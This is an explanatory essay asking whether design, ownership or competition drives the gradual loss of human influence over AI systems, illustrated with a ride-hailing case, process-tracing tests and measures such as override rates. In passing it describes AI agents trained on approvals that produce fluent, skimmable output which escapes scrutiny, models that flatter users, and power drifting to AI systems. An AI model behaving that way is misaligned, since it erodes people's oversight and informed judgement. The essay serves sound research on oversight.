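# How to Tell Whether Design or Ownership Is Eroding Human Influence Over AI Systems

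## Two explanations for people losing influence to AI systems

People lose influence to AI systems when software takes over decisions they used to make, or could at least contest, and leaves them no practical way to change the result. Some researchers blame the way developers build and train the systems, while others blame the systems' owners and what they stand to gain. The two explanations call for different remedies, but in many cases both seem at first to fit the facts.

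A ride-hailing app offers a driver a trip at a price set by an algorithm, and she has a few seconds to accept or refuse. She can't bargain or see how the price was calculated, and the support staff she can reach can't change the formula. According to the design explanation, she is powerless because the software hides how it sets prices, allows only a yes or no, and learns from what drivers accept. She would therefore be just as powerless if a city transport department or a drivers' cooperative ran the same software. According to the ownership explanation, the company wrote a pay rule that widens the gap between the passenger's fare and the driver's pay because its investors gain when that gap grows. Owners with other interests would, on this view, have written a different rule or stopped using the software.

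### Influence, design, ownership and control

Human influence is the degree to which the people who work with a system, or live with its effects, can change its decisions, rules or direction. People may be able to change one of these but not the others. The driver, for example, might get a single fare corrected but have no say over the formula, or over whether the company replaces her with a driverless car.

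Design is how developers build and train a system, including what they train it to maximise, what it shows its users, and where it stops to let a person step in. Capability is what the system can do, which researchers measure with tests or by the tasks it completes. Two equally capable systems can differ greatly in design. For example, one may pause for approval where the other carries on.

The owner has the legal right to the profits and to appoint whoever is in charge. The operator is the organisation that deploys the system, and it may not be the one that built it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) ask developers to change the software and operators to change training, shifts and incentives.

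Ownership is also different from day-to-day control. Shareholders own the ride-hailing company, but managers and engineers choose the pay formula. A hospital that licenses a diagnostic model doesn't own it but decides whether doctors may overrule it. A city can own a system that only the vendor knows how to alter. A sale of shares can leave all of these arrangements unchanged.

### Why systems that needed people served them

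Much of the current debate starts from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Its title has become the usual name for people slowly losing influence over economies, states and cultures, without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces human participation.

Kulveit and colleagues think these large systems have served people tolerably well so far partly because people steer them deliberately, such as by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The larger reason, they think, is that the systems could not run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. An economy like that has to produce roughly what people want, because people do the work and then spend the wages. States have depended on their citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and work as officials, who could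 refuse orders. Even the harm from bad ideologies was limited, because beliefs that ruined their believers tended to die out with them.

If AI does the work, this dependence on people disappears, and with it much of the leverage they never had to think about. Voting and consumer choice weaken too, because voters and consumers have less to withhold. Losses in one system then spread to others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the profits lobbying for policies that bring more of it. If the state supports displaced workers with taxes on AI, those workers depend on the state for income, while it no longer needs them for revenue. People might live comfortably this way for a long time while wealth grows and they have less say in how it is used.

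This is a forecast from mechanisms, and its best support is historical analogy, mainly to the rentier state, which lives on oil or other external income and so needs less from its citizens. Kulveit repeated the comparison in a CBS News piece, *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, noting that oil states tend to be authoritarian. Oil differs from AI in many ways, and the analogy doesn't show how much automation it would take before a democracy began to resemble a rentier state.

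Kulveit and colleagues write that the process needs no "deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems". Readers often take the paper to mean that nobody has to plan it, but this wording covers only AI systems and leaves open whether owners are planning it. The conclusion adds that individuals and institutions following their local incentives would be enough. The paper's examples of such incentives include AI companies resisting regulation for the sake of future profits, which is an owner's motive.

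### Competition as a third explanation

The competition explanation is that rivalry forces every operator to replace or bypass people, whoever owns it and whatever its managers would prefer. It rests on an incentive in the paper that fits neither of the first two explanations very well. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't, and may go under. CBS News illustrates this with an imaginary hammer manufacturer whose head knows the workers' families and wants to keep the workers on. A competitor installs robots, customers buy the cheapest hammer, and the first manufacturer ends up installing robots too. Armies face the same pressure from opposing armies.

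The idea predates current AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues credit Allan Dafoe with arguing in 2015 that economic and military competition constrains large-scale outcomes, even where everyone can temporarily make uncompetitive choices. They also cite MacInnes and others (2024), who, in work on how states treat their people, state the rule as "what is effective becomes mandatory". By this reasoning, if the drivers' cooperative in the ride-hailing case writes a generous pay rule, it loses passengers to a cheaper app and within a few years pays what that app pays.

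The paper also gives some support to the design and ownership explanations. On design, Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI labour will be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for anyone to oversee, and they propose requiring outputs that people can understand. On ownership, they describe how a company can turn economic power into policy. But they also think that owners may eventually lose out, citing Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. If that is the right precedent, ownership explains who loses influence first but does not reliably predict who keeps it.

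### The case for design

Margaret Mitchell, a research scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, and her co-authors argue in detail that design erodes human influence. They focus on AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, and on the people who are supposed to supervise them. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. She argued that the more a machine does, the more its supervisor's skill and awareness fade, so the supervisor is least prepared when the machine needs correcting.

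With agents, the supervisor is usually the user, who must approve actions faster than anyone can read them and soon stops reading. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which a tired user approves whatever sounds fluent, and the developer counts those approvals as success and trains the next version on them. That version produces more confident and skimmable summaries, which get even less scrutiny. This happens whenever the developer measures approval but users need careful checking, even if no developer intends it. The loop doesn't depend on who owns the developer, so a public agency that trained its agents on approval clicks should expect the same result.

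Their remedy includes what they call strategic friction, meaning steps that make the user think before or during the agent's work:

- The user records a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- The user chooses when to see the AI's output, or whether to see it at all.
- At high-stakes moments the system asks what evidence would change the user's mind.
- The agent cannot take a consequential step until the user has explicitly verified it.

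Others have reached similar conclusions from different starting points. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* covers the work of Renée Richardson Gosline, who recommends deliberate friction, or "speed bumps," because people fixate on AI-generated content even when they know it may be wrong. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes software that tracks what junior staff can do and gives them tasks just at the edge of their ability, with less help from the AI as they improve. This would protect their influence over the course of a career, whereas friction protects it in a single decision.

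Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as "potential" in their position paper. Studies of automation bias and of models that flatter their users support its parts, but the paper contains no measurement of the whole loop in operation. Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent acts and asks for permission, and that agents are improving faster than researchers can study the effects. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail.

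Proponents of the design explanation concede that, according to early evidence, users may like systems less when those systems curb overreliance. This is a problem for their explanation, because a company that depends on user numbers then has a reason to leave out features that do this. Several of their remedies also lie outside the software, such as dropping productivity targets that reward people for approving quickly. Whoever sets those targets answers to someone, so the ownership explanation becomes relevant.

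### The case for ownership

Mordecai Kurz, an emeritus professor of economics at Stanford, gives a broad version of the ownership explanation in his book *Private Power and Democracy's Decline* (2026). According to the summary in Boise State Public Radio's *Private Power and the Decline Of Democracy* (2026), Kurz argues that technology creates centres of market power, that technological competition does not remove them, and that this private power produces political inequality. He traces the current problems in the United States to the 1980s, when a policy of unregulated markets coincided with the information technology revolution.

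In an interview for Exame's *Monopólio das big techs coloca democracia em risco, alerta pesquisador* (2026), Kurz said that large firms, their executives and their main shareholders use lobbying and campaign finance to shape legislation and defeat opponents. Start-ups rarely threaten them, because nearly every successful one plans from the beginning to sell to an incumbent. He estimates that monopoly produced $25.1 trillion in capital gains on American stock markets between 1980 and 2017, more than half the value of all shares traded in the country in 2017. That estimate concerns monopoly in general, and most of the period it covers predates the current AI systems.

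Kurz also describes how owners' interests shape software. El HuffPost's *Un economista de Stanford, sobre las tecnológicas, la concentración de poder* reports his view that platforms use their algorithms to increase polarisation because polarised users are more active and activity is profitable. In his account, the harm comes from a design feature that exists because it is profitable.

Piergiuseppe Fortunato, an economist at the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development, applies the argument to AI in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026). A few firms control the computing power, data, chips and leading models that everyone else needs. As hospitals, banks and ministries come to rely on those models, a company's decision about access or pricing starts to work like a public rule that no public body made. Fortunato concludes that whether AI is compatible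 with democracy depends less on the technology than on how societies structure power over it.

Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, poses the matching thought experiment by asking what would have happened if AI had arrived in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, when inequality was low. He thinks today's extreme inequality will magnify the harm. This is the right question for testing the ownership explanation because it holds the technology fixed and varies who has power. But nobody can run the experiment, and mid-century America differed from today's in much besides the distribution of wealth. Kurz (2024), in *How Capitalism Became a Threat to Democracy*, comes closest to a historical answer. He recalls that Americans under both Roosevelts rejected the claim that industrial monopoly was natural and unstoppable, and that they curbed the owners while keeping the industry.

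Kurz and Kulveit's group disagree about how much competition there is. Kurz thinks it is too weak to restrain the dominant firms, while Kulveit and colleagues think it is strong enough to put any firm that keeps people involved at a disadvantage. Both could be right about different markets, since a handful of companies may dominate the supply of models while thousands of their customers compete fiercely. Anyone judging a particular case has to find out which market it belongs to.

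### When owners choose the design

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson reject the choice between the two explanations. In *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of technology since the Middle Ages, they argue that technology can develop in many directions and that powerful people choose the direction based on their interests and their vision of progress. Medieval improvements in farming enriched the nobility and the Church while peasants stayed poor. Early English industrialisation left most workers' incomes stagnant for decades. Workers did better once they had organised, won political rights, and found new tasks in industries that needed them. The same machine tools or software could monitor workers more closely or make them more skilled, depending on who takes part in the decision to commission them.

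On this mixed view, owners use design to take influence away. A successful redesign would then not count as evidence against the ownership explanation, because it may have worked by removing something the owners had put there. Kurz, a theorist of private power, comes close to the same position. According to the bookseller Ex Libris's description of his book, his policy proposal aims, among other things, for innovations that support workers instead of replacing them.

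*Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, a 1980 essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner, argues that some technical arrangements have political effects because someone chose them, knowingly or not, over workable alternatives. One of Winner's examples is a Chicago reaper factory in the 1880s, whose owner installed moulding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost. Because unskilled men could run the machines, the owner used them to break the skilled moulders' union, then abandoned them after three years. Winner's more famous example is weaker. Robert Moses supposedly built low bridges on Long Island to keep out buses and the poor people who rode them, but later scholars pointed out that the parkways barred buses anyway.

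Winner argued that other technologies require a particular social order, or at least fit one much better than another. An atomic bomb needs a strict chain of command under any government. This claim is stronger than that of Mitchell and her co-authors, who believe that developers could build agents differently and that supervisors would then keep their skills. If AI were like the bomb, redesign would achieve little, and the important decision would be whether to use it at all. Fortunato's argument slightly resembles Winner's, because he attributes the concentration of AI partly to the enormous fixed cost of training and running it, which a new owner would also face.

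The driver's case shows how hard it is to separate the effects of design from those of ownership. Matching thousands of cars to passengers in real time probably requires some central computation. It doesn't obviously require the company to set drivers' pay, since the app could let drivers post their own rates. But a company defending its pay formula has good reason to present the formula as a consequence of central matching.

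### What depends on the answer

A government that blames design will regulate features, for example by requiring an explanation of each fare or a human reviewer who can change it. One that blames ownership will turn to antitrust law, public provision or board seats for drivers. If competition is the cause, either policy can fail unless it also covers rival operators. Kulveit and colleagues warn that even rules that cover every operator come under pressure, because the more profit a limit on AI costs firms, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that refuse such limits may grow richer than those that accept them.

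A wrong diagnosis can lead to a remedy that doesn't restore people's influence. A city might buy a ride-hailing company but keep its pricing software, and drivers would have no more say than they had under the investors. Or it might leave the owners in place and order them to explain every fare, which would give drivers a clear account of a pay rule they still couldn't change.

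## What each explanation predicts, and which observations can tell them apart

Each explanation implies what would have happened if the software or its owner had been different. If design is to blame, transferring the ride-hailing company's software unchanged to a drivers' cooperative would not have given drivers more say, but the same investors could have done so by running different software.

People who blame ownership expect the handover to matter. They disagree more about what would happen if the same investors ran different software. Some expect drivers to gain, because the investors used the old software to control them. Others expect the investors to control drivers in other ways, perhaps through contracts or account suspension rules.

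The competition explanation predicts that if a company's rivals disappeared while its owner and software stayed the same, the company could keep people involved without going out of business.

Nobody can see both versions of events, since the company either handed over its software or didn't. Researchers look instead for cases that come close, such as a city that runs the same software as a private firm. If the new owner gains from people having a say, the three explanations make these predictions:

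| Comparison | Design | Ownership | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public body runs the same system as a private firm | Same loss of influence | Less loss | Less loss only if the public body has no rivals to match |
| A cooperative competes with investor-owned firms | Same loss if the software is the same | Less loss for the members, and the difference lasts | Less loss at first, then the cooperative comes to resemble its rivals |
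| A system changes owner while the technology and the market stay the same | No change | Influence rises | No lasting change |
| Ownership becomes more concentrated while capability stays the same | No change | More loss | Less loss, if the dominant firm has room to spare |
| A law mandates a design feature | Influence rises | Influence rises if owners relied on the old design, and little changes if they have other means | Influence rises if the law binds every rival, and otherwise the gain fades |

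The ownership explanation predicts that people's influence will change under an owner who wants different things, but the change may be for the worse. If a police ministry buys a surveillance system and people end up with less say than they had under the previous owner, that also supports the ownership explanation. An investigator should write down what the new owner wants before looking at the results, because otherwise almost any outcome can seem to fit.

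The ownership and competition explanations both predict that drivers in a new cooperative will do better in its first year, so a short study can't tell them apart. The two differ on whether drivers will still be doing better after the cooperative has had to match its rivals' prices for several years.

### Where competition and ownership predict opposite results

A dominant firm with comfortable profits can afford to pay someone to review every suspended account, while a firm in a crowded market may not be able to. If competition is eroding human influence, people should keep more of it in the dominant firm, and the erosion should slow as a market becomes more concentrated.

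Those who blame ownership expect the reverse, because drivers who dislike a dominant firm have nowhere else to go and its owners can therefore take more from them. Kurz, who traces the problem to monopoly, would expect it to be worst at the dominant firm. The comparison has to hold capability constant, because a more capable system can replace more people whoever owns it. Separating the effects of capability and ownership takes statistical work.

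Market share is only a rough guide to how easily a firm can afford to keep people involved. Two firms can split a whole market and still undercut each other every week, so an investigator also needs to look at profit margins. A firm with high margins may still choose not to keep people involved, because the competition explanation implies only that it could afford to. It would be more telling if a firm could easily afford to keep people involved and removed them anyway. Competition would then be a poor explanation, unless the managers feared a rival that hadn't yet arrived.

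Kulveit and colleagues suggest why competitive pressure might vary from place to place. Employing people means paying minimum wages, social contributions and taxes, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. If competition is the cause, people should lose influence faster where this cost difference is larger, even among firms with similar owners and the same software. The other two explanations don't obviously predict this.

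### When ownership works through design

These comparisons are harder to interpret because ownership and design don't vary independently. Owners choose designs or appoint the people who do, so design can be a mediator, the statistical term for a link between a cause and its effect.

Suppose a researcher scores drivers' influence from 0 to 100 in many ride-hailing systems. Some systems control drivers tightly, and others make it easy for drivers to override a decision. All the numbers here are invented.

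| Owner | Score with tight control | Score with easy override | Share choosing tight control | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 20 | 35 | 90% | 21.5 |
| Cooperative | 25 | 40 | 20% | 37 |

The investors' average is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 35, or 21.5. The cooperatives' average is 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 40, or 37. That leaves a gap of 15.5 points, which has two parts:

- **Direct effect:** With the same software, drivers in a cooperative score 5 points higher. They might, for example, be able to vote out the manager.
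- **Effect through design:** Easy override is worth 15 points under either owner, and cooperatives choose it 70 percentage points more often. That accounts for 0.7 × 15, or 10.5 points.

Because the owners chose the design, comparing only systems with the same software removes most of the effect of ownership. The gap is 15.5 points between the overall averages but 5 points among systems with the same software. One researcher could therefore blame ownership while another, using the smaller gap, decides that it hardly matters. Holding design fixed would be sensible if design merely happened to vary with ownership.

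Both researchers have the arithmetic right, but they have answered different questions. For a typical investor-owned system, starting from the average of 21.5, the gains would be:

| Change | New score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperative takes over and keeps the software as it is | 26.5 | 5 |
| The investors stay and a law requires easy override | 35 | 13.5 |
| A cooperative takes over and chooses its own software | 37 | 15.5 |
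| A cooperative takes over and a law requires easy override | 40 | 18.5 |

The design explanation is more useful for deciding what to change inside a system, since switching the software adds 15 points and switching the owner adds 5. Its prediction that the same software has the same effect under any owner is slightly wrong. The ownership explanation better accounts for why so many drivers have the restrictive software, and it correctly predicts that a new owner who is free to choose will bring a large improvement.

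Suppose price competition pushes the cooperatives in the same example to choose tight control 90% of the time, as investors do. Their average falls from 37 to 26.5, although ownership hasn't changed and each version of the software works as it did before. The gap between the two kinds of owner shrinks to 5 points, which is the direct effect of ownership. A researcher who visited only after this shift might conclude that ownership had never mattered much.

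The total gap splits neatly into the two parts only because easy override adds the same 15 points under both kinds of owner. Suppose cooperatives train drivers to challenge decisions, and therefore score 50 with easy override instead of 40. The total gap grows to 23.5 points, and the direct effect is 6 points if both kinds of owner choose software as investors do, or 13 if both choose as cooperatives do. Neither figure is more correct, so a study that reports a single "direct effect" of ownership should state which mix of designs it assumes.

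The calculation also assumes that nothing else affects both ownership and design. If crowded markets tend to attract investors and also push firms towards tight control, some of the 15.5 points are due to the market. To avoid this confounding, the mixing of effects from causes that vary together, the researcher should compare firms in equally crowded markets.

### How much one observation should count

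Investigators rarely have a full set of scores for a real case and are more likely to have a few documents, some interviews and a record of what happened after a law changed. Political scientists use such evidence to judge rival explanations of a single case, a method they call process tracing. Some base it on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the other.

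In *Process Tracing with Bayes*, Bennett (2014) gives the example of an investigator who thinks an explanation is 40% likely to be right. The chance of finding a certain piece of evidence is 20% if the explanation is right and 5% if it is wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.05, or 4. The starting odds are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. Finding the evidence multiplies these odds by 4, giving 8 to 3, or a probability of about 73%.

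If a finding is equally likely under both explanations, the ratio is 1 and the finding should not change the investigator's belief, however striking it seems. A ratio below 1 counts against an explanation even when the finding fits it. For example, a finding with a 50% chance under the ownership explanation and a 90% chance under the design explanation fits both, but it should make the investigator less inclined to blame ownership.

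This method requires comparing each explanation with specific rivals. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) gives the example of a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other suspect is a stranger, but weak evidence if the only other suspect is the owner's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. Similarly, we can't say how likely a finding would be if ownership weren't to blame until we specify what is to blame instead.

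The explanations can also overlap, as the ride-hailing figures show. Zaks (2017) notes in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)* that mutually exclusive explanations are very rare in social science. To handle such overlap, Fairfield and Charman turn two causes into five separate hypotheses, ranging from "predominantly" one cause, through an equal mixture, to "predominantly" the other. For AI systems, it would also help to list "owners chose the design for their own gain" as a separate hypothesis, because it shares many predictions with the design explanation.

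### Four tests from process tracing

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence into four kinds of test, which Bennett later developed. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sets out what follows from passing or failing each one:

- **Straw in the wind:** Passing makes an explanation slightly more plausible and failing makes it slightly less so.
- **Hoop:** An explanation has to pass to remain a serious candidate, but passing does little to confirm it.
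- **Smoking gun:** Passing strongly supports an explanation, but failing does it little harm.
- **Doubly decisive:** Passing confirms one explanation and rules out the others, while failing rules it out.

Here is one example of each for the claim that ownership explains the drivers' loss of influence. The probabilities are again invented, except those for the smoking gun, which come from Bennett.

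| Test | Evidence | Chance if ownership is to blame | Chance if it isn't | Ratio if found | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The company boasts to investors about savings from automation | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Hoop | Managers can change the pay formula when they want to | 95% | 70% | 1.4 | 0.17 |
| Smoking gun | The company knowingly keeps a feature that costs it money but weakens drivers | 20% | 5% | 4 | 0.84 |
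| Doubly decisive | A city assigns districts by lot to the company or a cooperative, and drivers gain more say under the cooperative | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.05 |

The boast is weak evidence because companies of every kind announce savings. The hoop test is more useful when the explanation fails it. If managers have tried and failed to change the pay formula, the owners' wishes are probably not keeping it in place. Kulveit and colleagues raise this possibility when they distinguish between AI concentrating power in a small group of people and power passing to the AI systems themselves.

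The costly, inferior moulding machines in Winner's reaper factory are close to conclusive evidence that the owner used technology against workers, because neither technical merit nor price competition explains them very well. Most owners who do this will leave no such evidence, because the technology will also save them money, so failing to find it is only a weak reason to rule out that motive.

The lottery would show whether a change of owner matters, but not how much of the effect comes from changes the owner makes to the design. The city could find out by requiring each owner to keep the original software in half of its districts. Collier, following Bennett, notes that single tests this decisive are rare in social science, but that several weaker tests can be as decisive together. His example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer is found dead. Hoop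 tests rule out the two human suspects, and four weaker clues together suggest that the horse killed him.

The same evidence can count as a different kind of test depending on what the investigator assumes. A surgical knife found on the dead trainer is a smoking gun for a plan to hurt the horse if carrying such a knife is extraordinary, but a straw in the wind if it is only a little odd. Likewise, the ride-hailing company's costly feature is strong evidence only if managers knew what it cost. If they expected it to save money, the feature may have been a mistake.

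Methodologists have since questioned this scheme. Bennett regrets having called some tests necessary or sufficient, because an investigator can never be certain that an explanation is true or false. Fairfield and Charman would drop the four names because evidence varies continuously in strength. They prefer to measure that strength in decibels, defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Bennett's smoking gun, with a ratio of 4, measures only 6 decibels, while they suggest about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, for decisive evidence.

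They also warn that any numbers attached to documents and interviews will be partly arbitrary. The numbers are still useful when two people disagree, because comparing them shows whether the dispute is about the starting odds or a particular piece of evidence.

### Why a successful mandate proves little

Suppose a law requires the company to let drivers override fares, and the drivers' influence rises. This result is only weak evidence for the design explanation over the ownership explanation, because both predict it. Supporters of the design explanation might have given it an 80% chance. Someone who thinks the investors chose the old software to control drivers would also expect drivers to gain when the law took it away, but might have said 75%, since the investors could find a way around the law.

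The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.75, or about 1.07. An investigator who thought the design explanation was 40% likely should now think it is just under 42% likely. If the mandate had failed, the ratio would have been 0.20 / 0.25, or 0.8, which isn't much more informative.

The success does count against a stronger version of the ownership explanation, in which owners have enough other means of control that the software hardly matters. If someone who holds that view gave the mandate only a 20% chance of success, the ratio in favour of design is 4. The result shows that design affects influence, but not who or what was responsible for the design.

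The company's later behaviour may be more informative. For example, it might comply with the override rule and then begin suspending drivers who use the override. If the investigator thinks this is 60% likely when owners want control and 20% likely when the original design was just careless, the likelihood ratio is 3 to 1 in favour of ownership. A firm struggling against rivals that the law doesn't cover might do the same, so its profit margins matter here too.

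The pattern of the loss can also provide evidence. Wang (2026) argues that different causes of the same general outcome usually leave different features in it, which investigators can check against each hypothesis. Applied to the ride-hailing company, that suggests looking at which decisions drivers have lost:

- **Ownership:** Drivers lose their say over decisions that affect profit, such as pay, and keep it over decisions that cost the owners little.
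- **Design:** They lose it wherever the software is too fast or too opaque to question, including where the owners have nothing to gain.
- **Competition:** They lose it soon after a rival cuts its prices or staff, and mostly in the cities where that rival operates.

Even if drivers lost influence before the company installed the software, though, that doesn't rule out its design as the cause. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop investing in people's skills as soon as they foresee automation, so people can lose influence because of a system that isn't yet in use.

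### When three findings count as one

Several modest pieces of evidence can together make a strong case. If three independent indicators each have a ratio of 3 in favour of ownership, their combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. An investigator who was initially 40% confident in the ownership explanation would end up about 95% confident.

Now suppose the three indicators are a newspaper report that investors ordered a harsher pay formula, a think-tank paper that cites the report, and an interview with a former employee who read about the order in the same newspaper. The report still has a ratio of 3. Once it is published, the other two are about equally likely whether or not its story is true, so each has a ratio close to 1. The combined ratio is about 3 × 1 × 1 = 3, and the investigator should end at 67%. Partial overlap falls between these cases. If the employee had also seen a draft of the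 formula, the interview might have a ratio of 1.5.

The general rule is to judge each new piece of evidence in light of what the investigator already knows. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the evidence as "source S stated X" and asking how likely the source would be to say this under each explanation. An executive's statement that the technology requires central control of pay is almost no evidence for the design explanation, because the executive would probably say so if it were true and would also have good reason to say so if the real motive were profit. An admission that drivers could safely set their own rates would be much more informative, because it goes against the company's interests.

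Two pieces of evidence can be independent under one explanation and linked under another. Suppose two ride-hailing companies with different investors stop using human reviewers within a month of each other. If each company's owners acted for their own reasons, the timing is a coincidence, and an investigator who had seen the first decision might give the second a 30% chance of following within a month. If competition is to blame, the second company was reacting to the first, and the chance might be 90%. The timing therefore favours competition by 3 to 1, which an investigator would miss by counting the two decisions as separate evidence of greedy owners.

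## Choosing a measure of human influence

To test the explanations, an investigator has to measure influence the same way on both sides of a comparison. Suppose a city reports that its benefits officers change 4% of the software's recommendations, while a private contractor reports that 30% of appeals against its software succeed. These two numbers don't show whether people have more influence under the city or under the contractor.

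Before collecting any numbers, an investigator should decide whose influence to measure and at what level (a decision, a rule or the system's direction). *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that it always depends on who is in control and at what level. For example, a benefits officer who changes a recommendation controls one decision, but the claimant may control nothing, and neither may be able to change the rule behind the recommendation.

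The timing of the measurement also matters. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that only gives advice gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, so a safety check at launch measures a level of influence that will change with use. Comparing a two-year-old public system with a private one installed last month would confuse the effect of ownership with the effect of habit.

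### Six candidates

| Measure | What it captures | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | How often the responsible person changes a recommendation | The operator, in its logs |
| Success of appeals | Whether people can get a decision about them reversed | The operator, and courts or ombudsmen for outside appeals |
| Power to change the rules | Whether people can alter how the system treats everyone | The owner, in contracts, board minutes and software change records |
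| Ability to leave | Whether people can refuse the system without a large loss | The operator knows who left, but only surveys show why and at what cost |
| Share of the proceeds | Bargaining power, as far as it shows up in money | Companies, tax authorities and workers with their own receipts |
| Distorted beliefs and delegated judgement | Whether people still form their own views when they use a chatbot | The chatbot's developer, in conversation logs |

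Most of this data belongs to the organisation under investigation. Freedom of information law may force a public body to release it, but a private firm can often refuse. If the firms that volunteer their data are those where human influence has eroded least, the comparison will understate the erosion under private ownership.

Some measures also favour one explanation from the start. Members of a cooperative have votes by definition, so an investigator who measures influence by voting rights will find that ownership matters, whether or not those votes affect any decisions. Counting override buttons similarly favours the design explanation. Counting what people managed to change is safer.

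### How to read an override rate

Suppose a system errs in 10% of cases and staff can spot half of the errors. If they correct every error they spot, they will change about 5% of recommendations. If they change only 0.5%, that suggests they are deferring to the software. But if the system errs in only 1% of cases, staff who correct every error they spot will change about 0.5% of recommendations, so the same rate would not suggest deference.

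Deference isn't the only worrying explanation, either. The override rate is the product of three quantities, at least while staff leave correct recommendations alone:

| Situation | Cases with errors | Errors staff spot | Spotted errors staff correct | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive staff | 10% | 50% | 100% | 5% |
| Staff who defer | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Staff who can't see the errors | 10% | 5% | 100% | 0.5% |
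| A very accurate system | 1% | 50% | 100% | 0.5% |

Knowing whether staff defer to the system or fail to see its errors can help an investigator choose between design and ownership as explanations. If staff see errors and let them pass, the investigator should ask who set their targets and what happens to people who fall short. If staff can't see the errors, the software may not show its reasoning, or staff may have lost the skill to check it, as Bainbridge warned. Understaffing could also keep them from seeing errors, so this distinction isn't conclusive.

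To fill in the table for a real system, independent reviewers can decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's recommendation. Supervisors can also plant known errors and count how many of them staff catch, as airports do by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans.

A high override rate can also mislead. Staff who changed 5% of recommendations at random would have the same override rate as the attentive staff in the table, but nine out of ten of their changes would replace a correct recommendation. A manager told to raise the override rate could easily produce this result.

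For comparisons between owners, the share of known errors that staff correct is a better measure than the override rate, which also depends on how often the software errs. For example, a public agency might use software for routine claims, with errors in 1% of them, while a private contractor uses it for disputed claims, with errors in 10%. If equally careful staff correct half of the errors at each, they would override 0.5% of recommendations at the agency and 5% at the contractor. Comparing only the override rates would suggest that the contractor gave its staff ten times as much influence, even though both groups correct the same share of errors.

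### Appeals, rules, exit and money

The success rate of appeals depends heavily on who appeals. Suppose two ride-hailing companies each suspend 1,000 drivers, 100 of them wrongly. One company hides its appeal form, so only 20 drivers appeal and 10 win. The other puts an appeal button on the suspension notice, so 400 appeal and 80 win. The success rate is 50% at the first company and 20% at the second, although drivers at the second company got eight times as many suspensions reversed. Reversals per 1,000 decisions would be a fairer measure, preferably reported with an estimate of how many decisions were wrong.

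Power over the rules lasts longer than a successful appeal, but it is harder to measure. An investigator could list the changes that drivers asked for in a year, then check how many the company made and how many of those it would have made anyway. Formal rights are a poor substitute for this measure because people can keep them after losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, describe a future in which elections continue while politicians rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the current law is.

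People who can leave have some influence even if they never complain, because the operator has to keep them. But when few people leave, those who stay may be content or trapped. Kulveit and colleagues expect that some parts of culture may eventually be accessible only through AI, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. The ability to leave is also a bad measure for comparing public and private systems. A benefits claimant can't take her claim to a rival government, so a public agency would score badly even if it gave her far more say over her case.

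Drivers' share of each fare is easier to measure than any of these. A falling share may mean that drivers have lost bargaining power, or that the company now pays for their insurance or fuel. The share also measures money, which is not the same as influence. Labour's share of national income has the further problem that either automation or market power could lower it.

### Metrics for whole societies

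Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for tracking disempowerment and group them as economic, cultural or political. The table also separates metrics that would mostly record a decline from those that could help explain it.

| Area | Mostly record decline | Could help separate the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share of GDP, counted apart from labour and capital; the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | The fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make; how much AI systems spend without supervision |
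| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that people mainly create; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; changes in how culture spreads | Tests of how well AI systems persuade people, move them emotionally or create ideologies; monitoring of deployed systems' influence on users |
| Politics | The complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand it; the role of AI in legal processes, policy and security forces | How well traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes |

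A doubling of AI's share of GDP would be about equally likely whether design, ownership or competition was eroding human influence, so it does little to show which one is responsible. AI's share of GDP is also a national figure, which can't be matched to a particular owner or piece of software.

Investigators can measure each metric in the right-hand column for one organisation or one system at a time. They could compare the fraction of decisions that AI makes in cooperatives and in investor-owned firms that use the same software. They could test how persuasive a model is as its developer trained it, then test it again with a company's sales instructions. For the political metric, they could check whether AI systems changed in cities that voted to restrict them, and whether that depended on who owned the system.

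Kulveit and colleagues admit that many of these large systems have no external reference point for measuring their alignment with human interests. They also leave open how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. For example, if AI makes 60% of a firm's major decisions, its managers may be free to reverse any of them or may have forgotten how.

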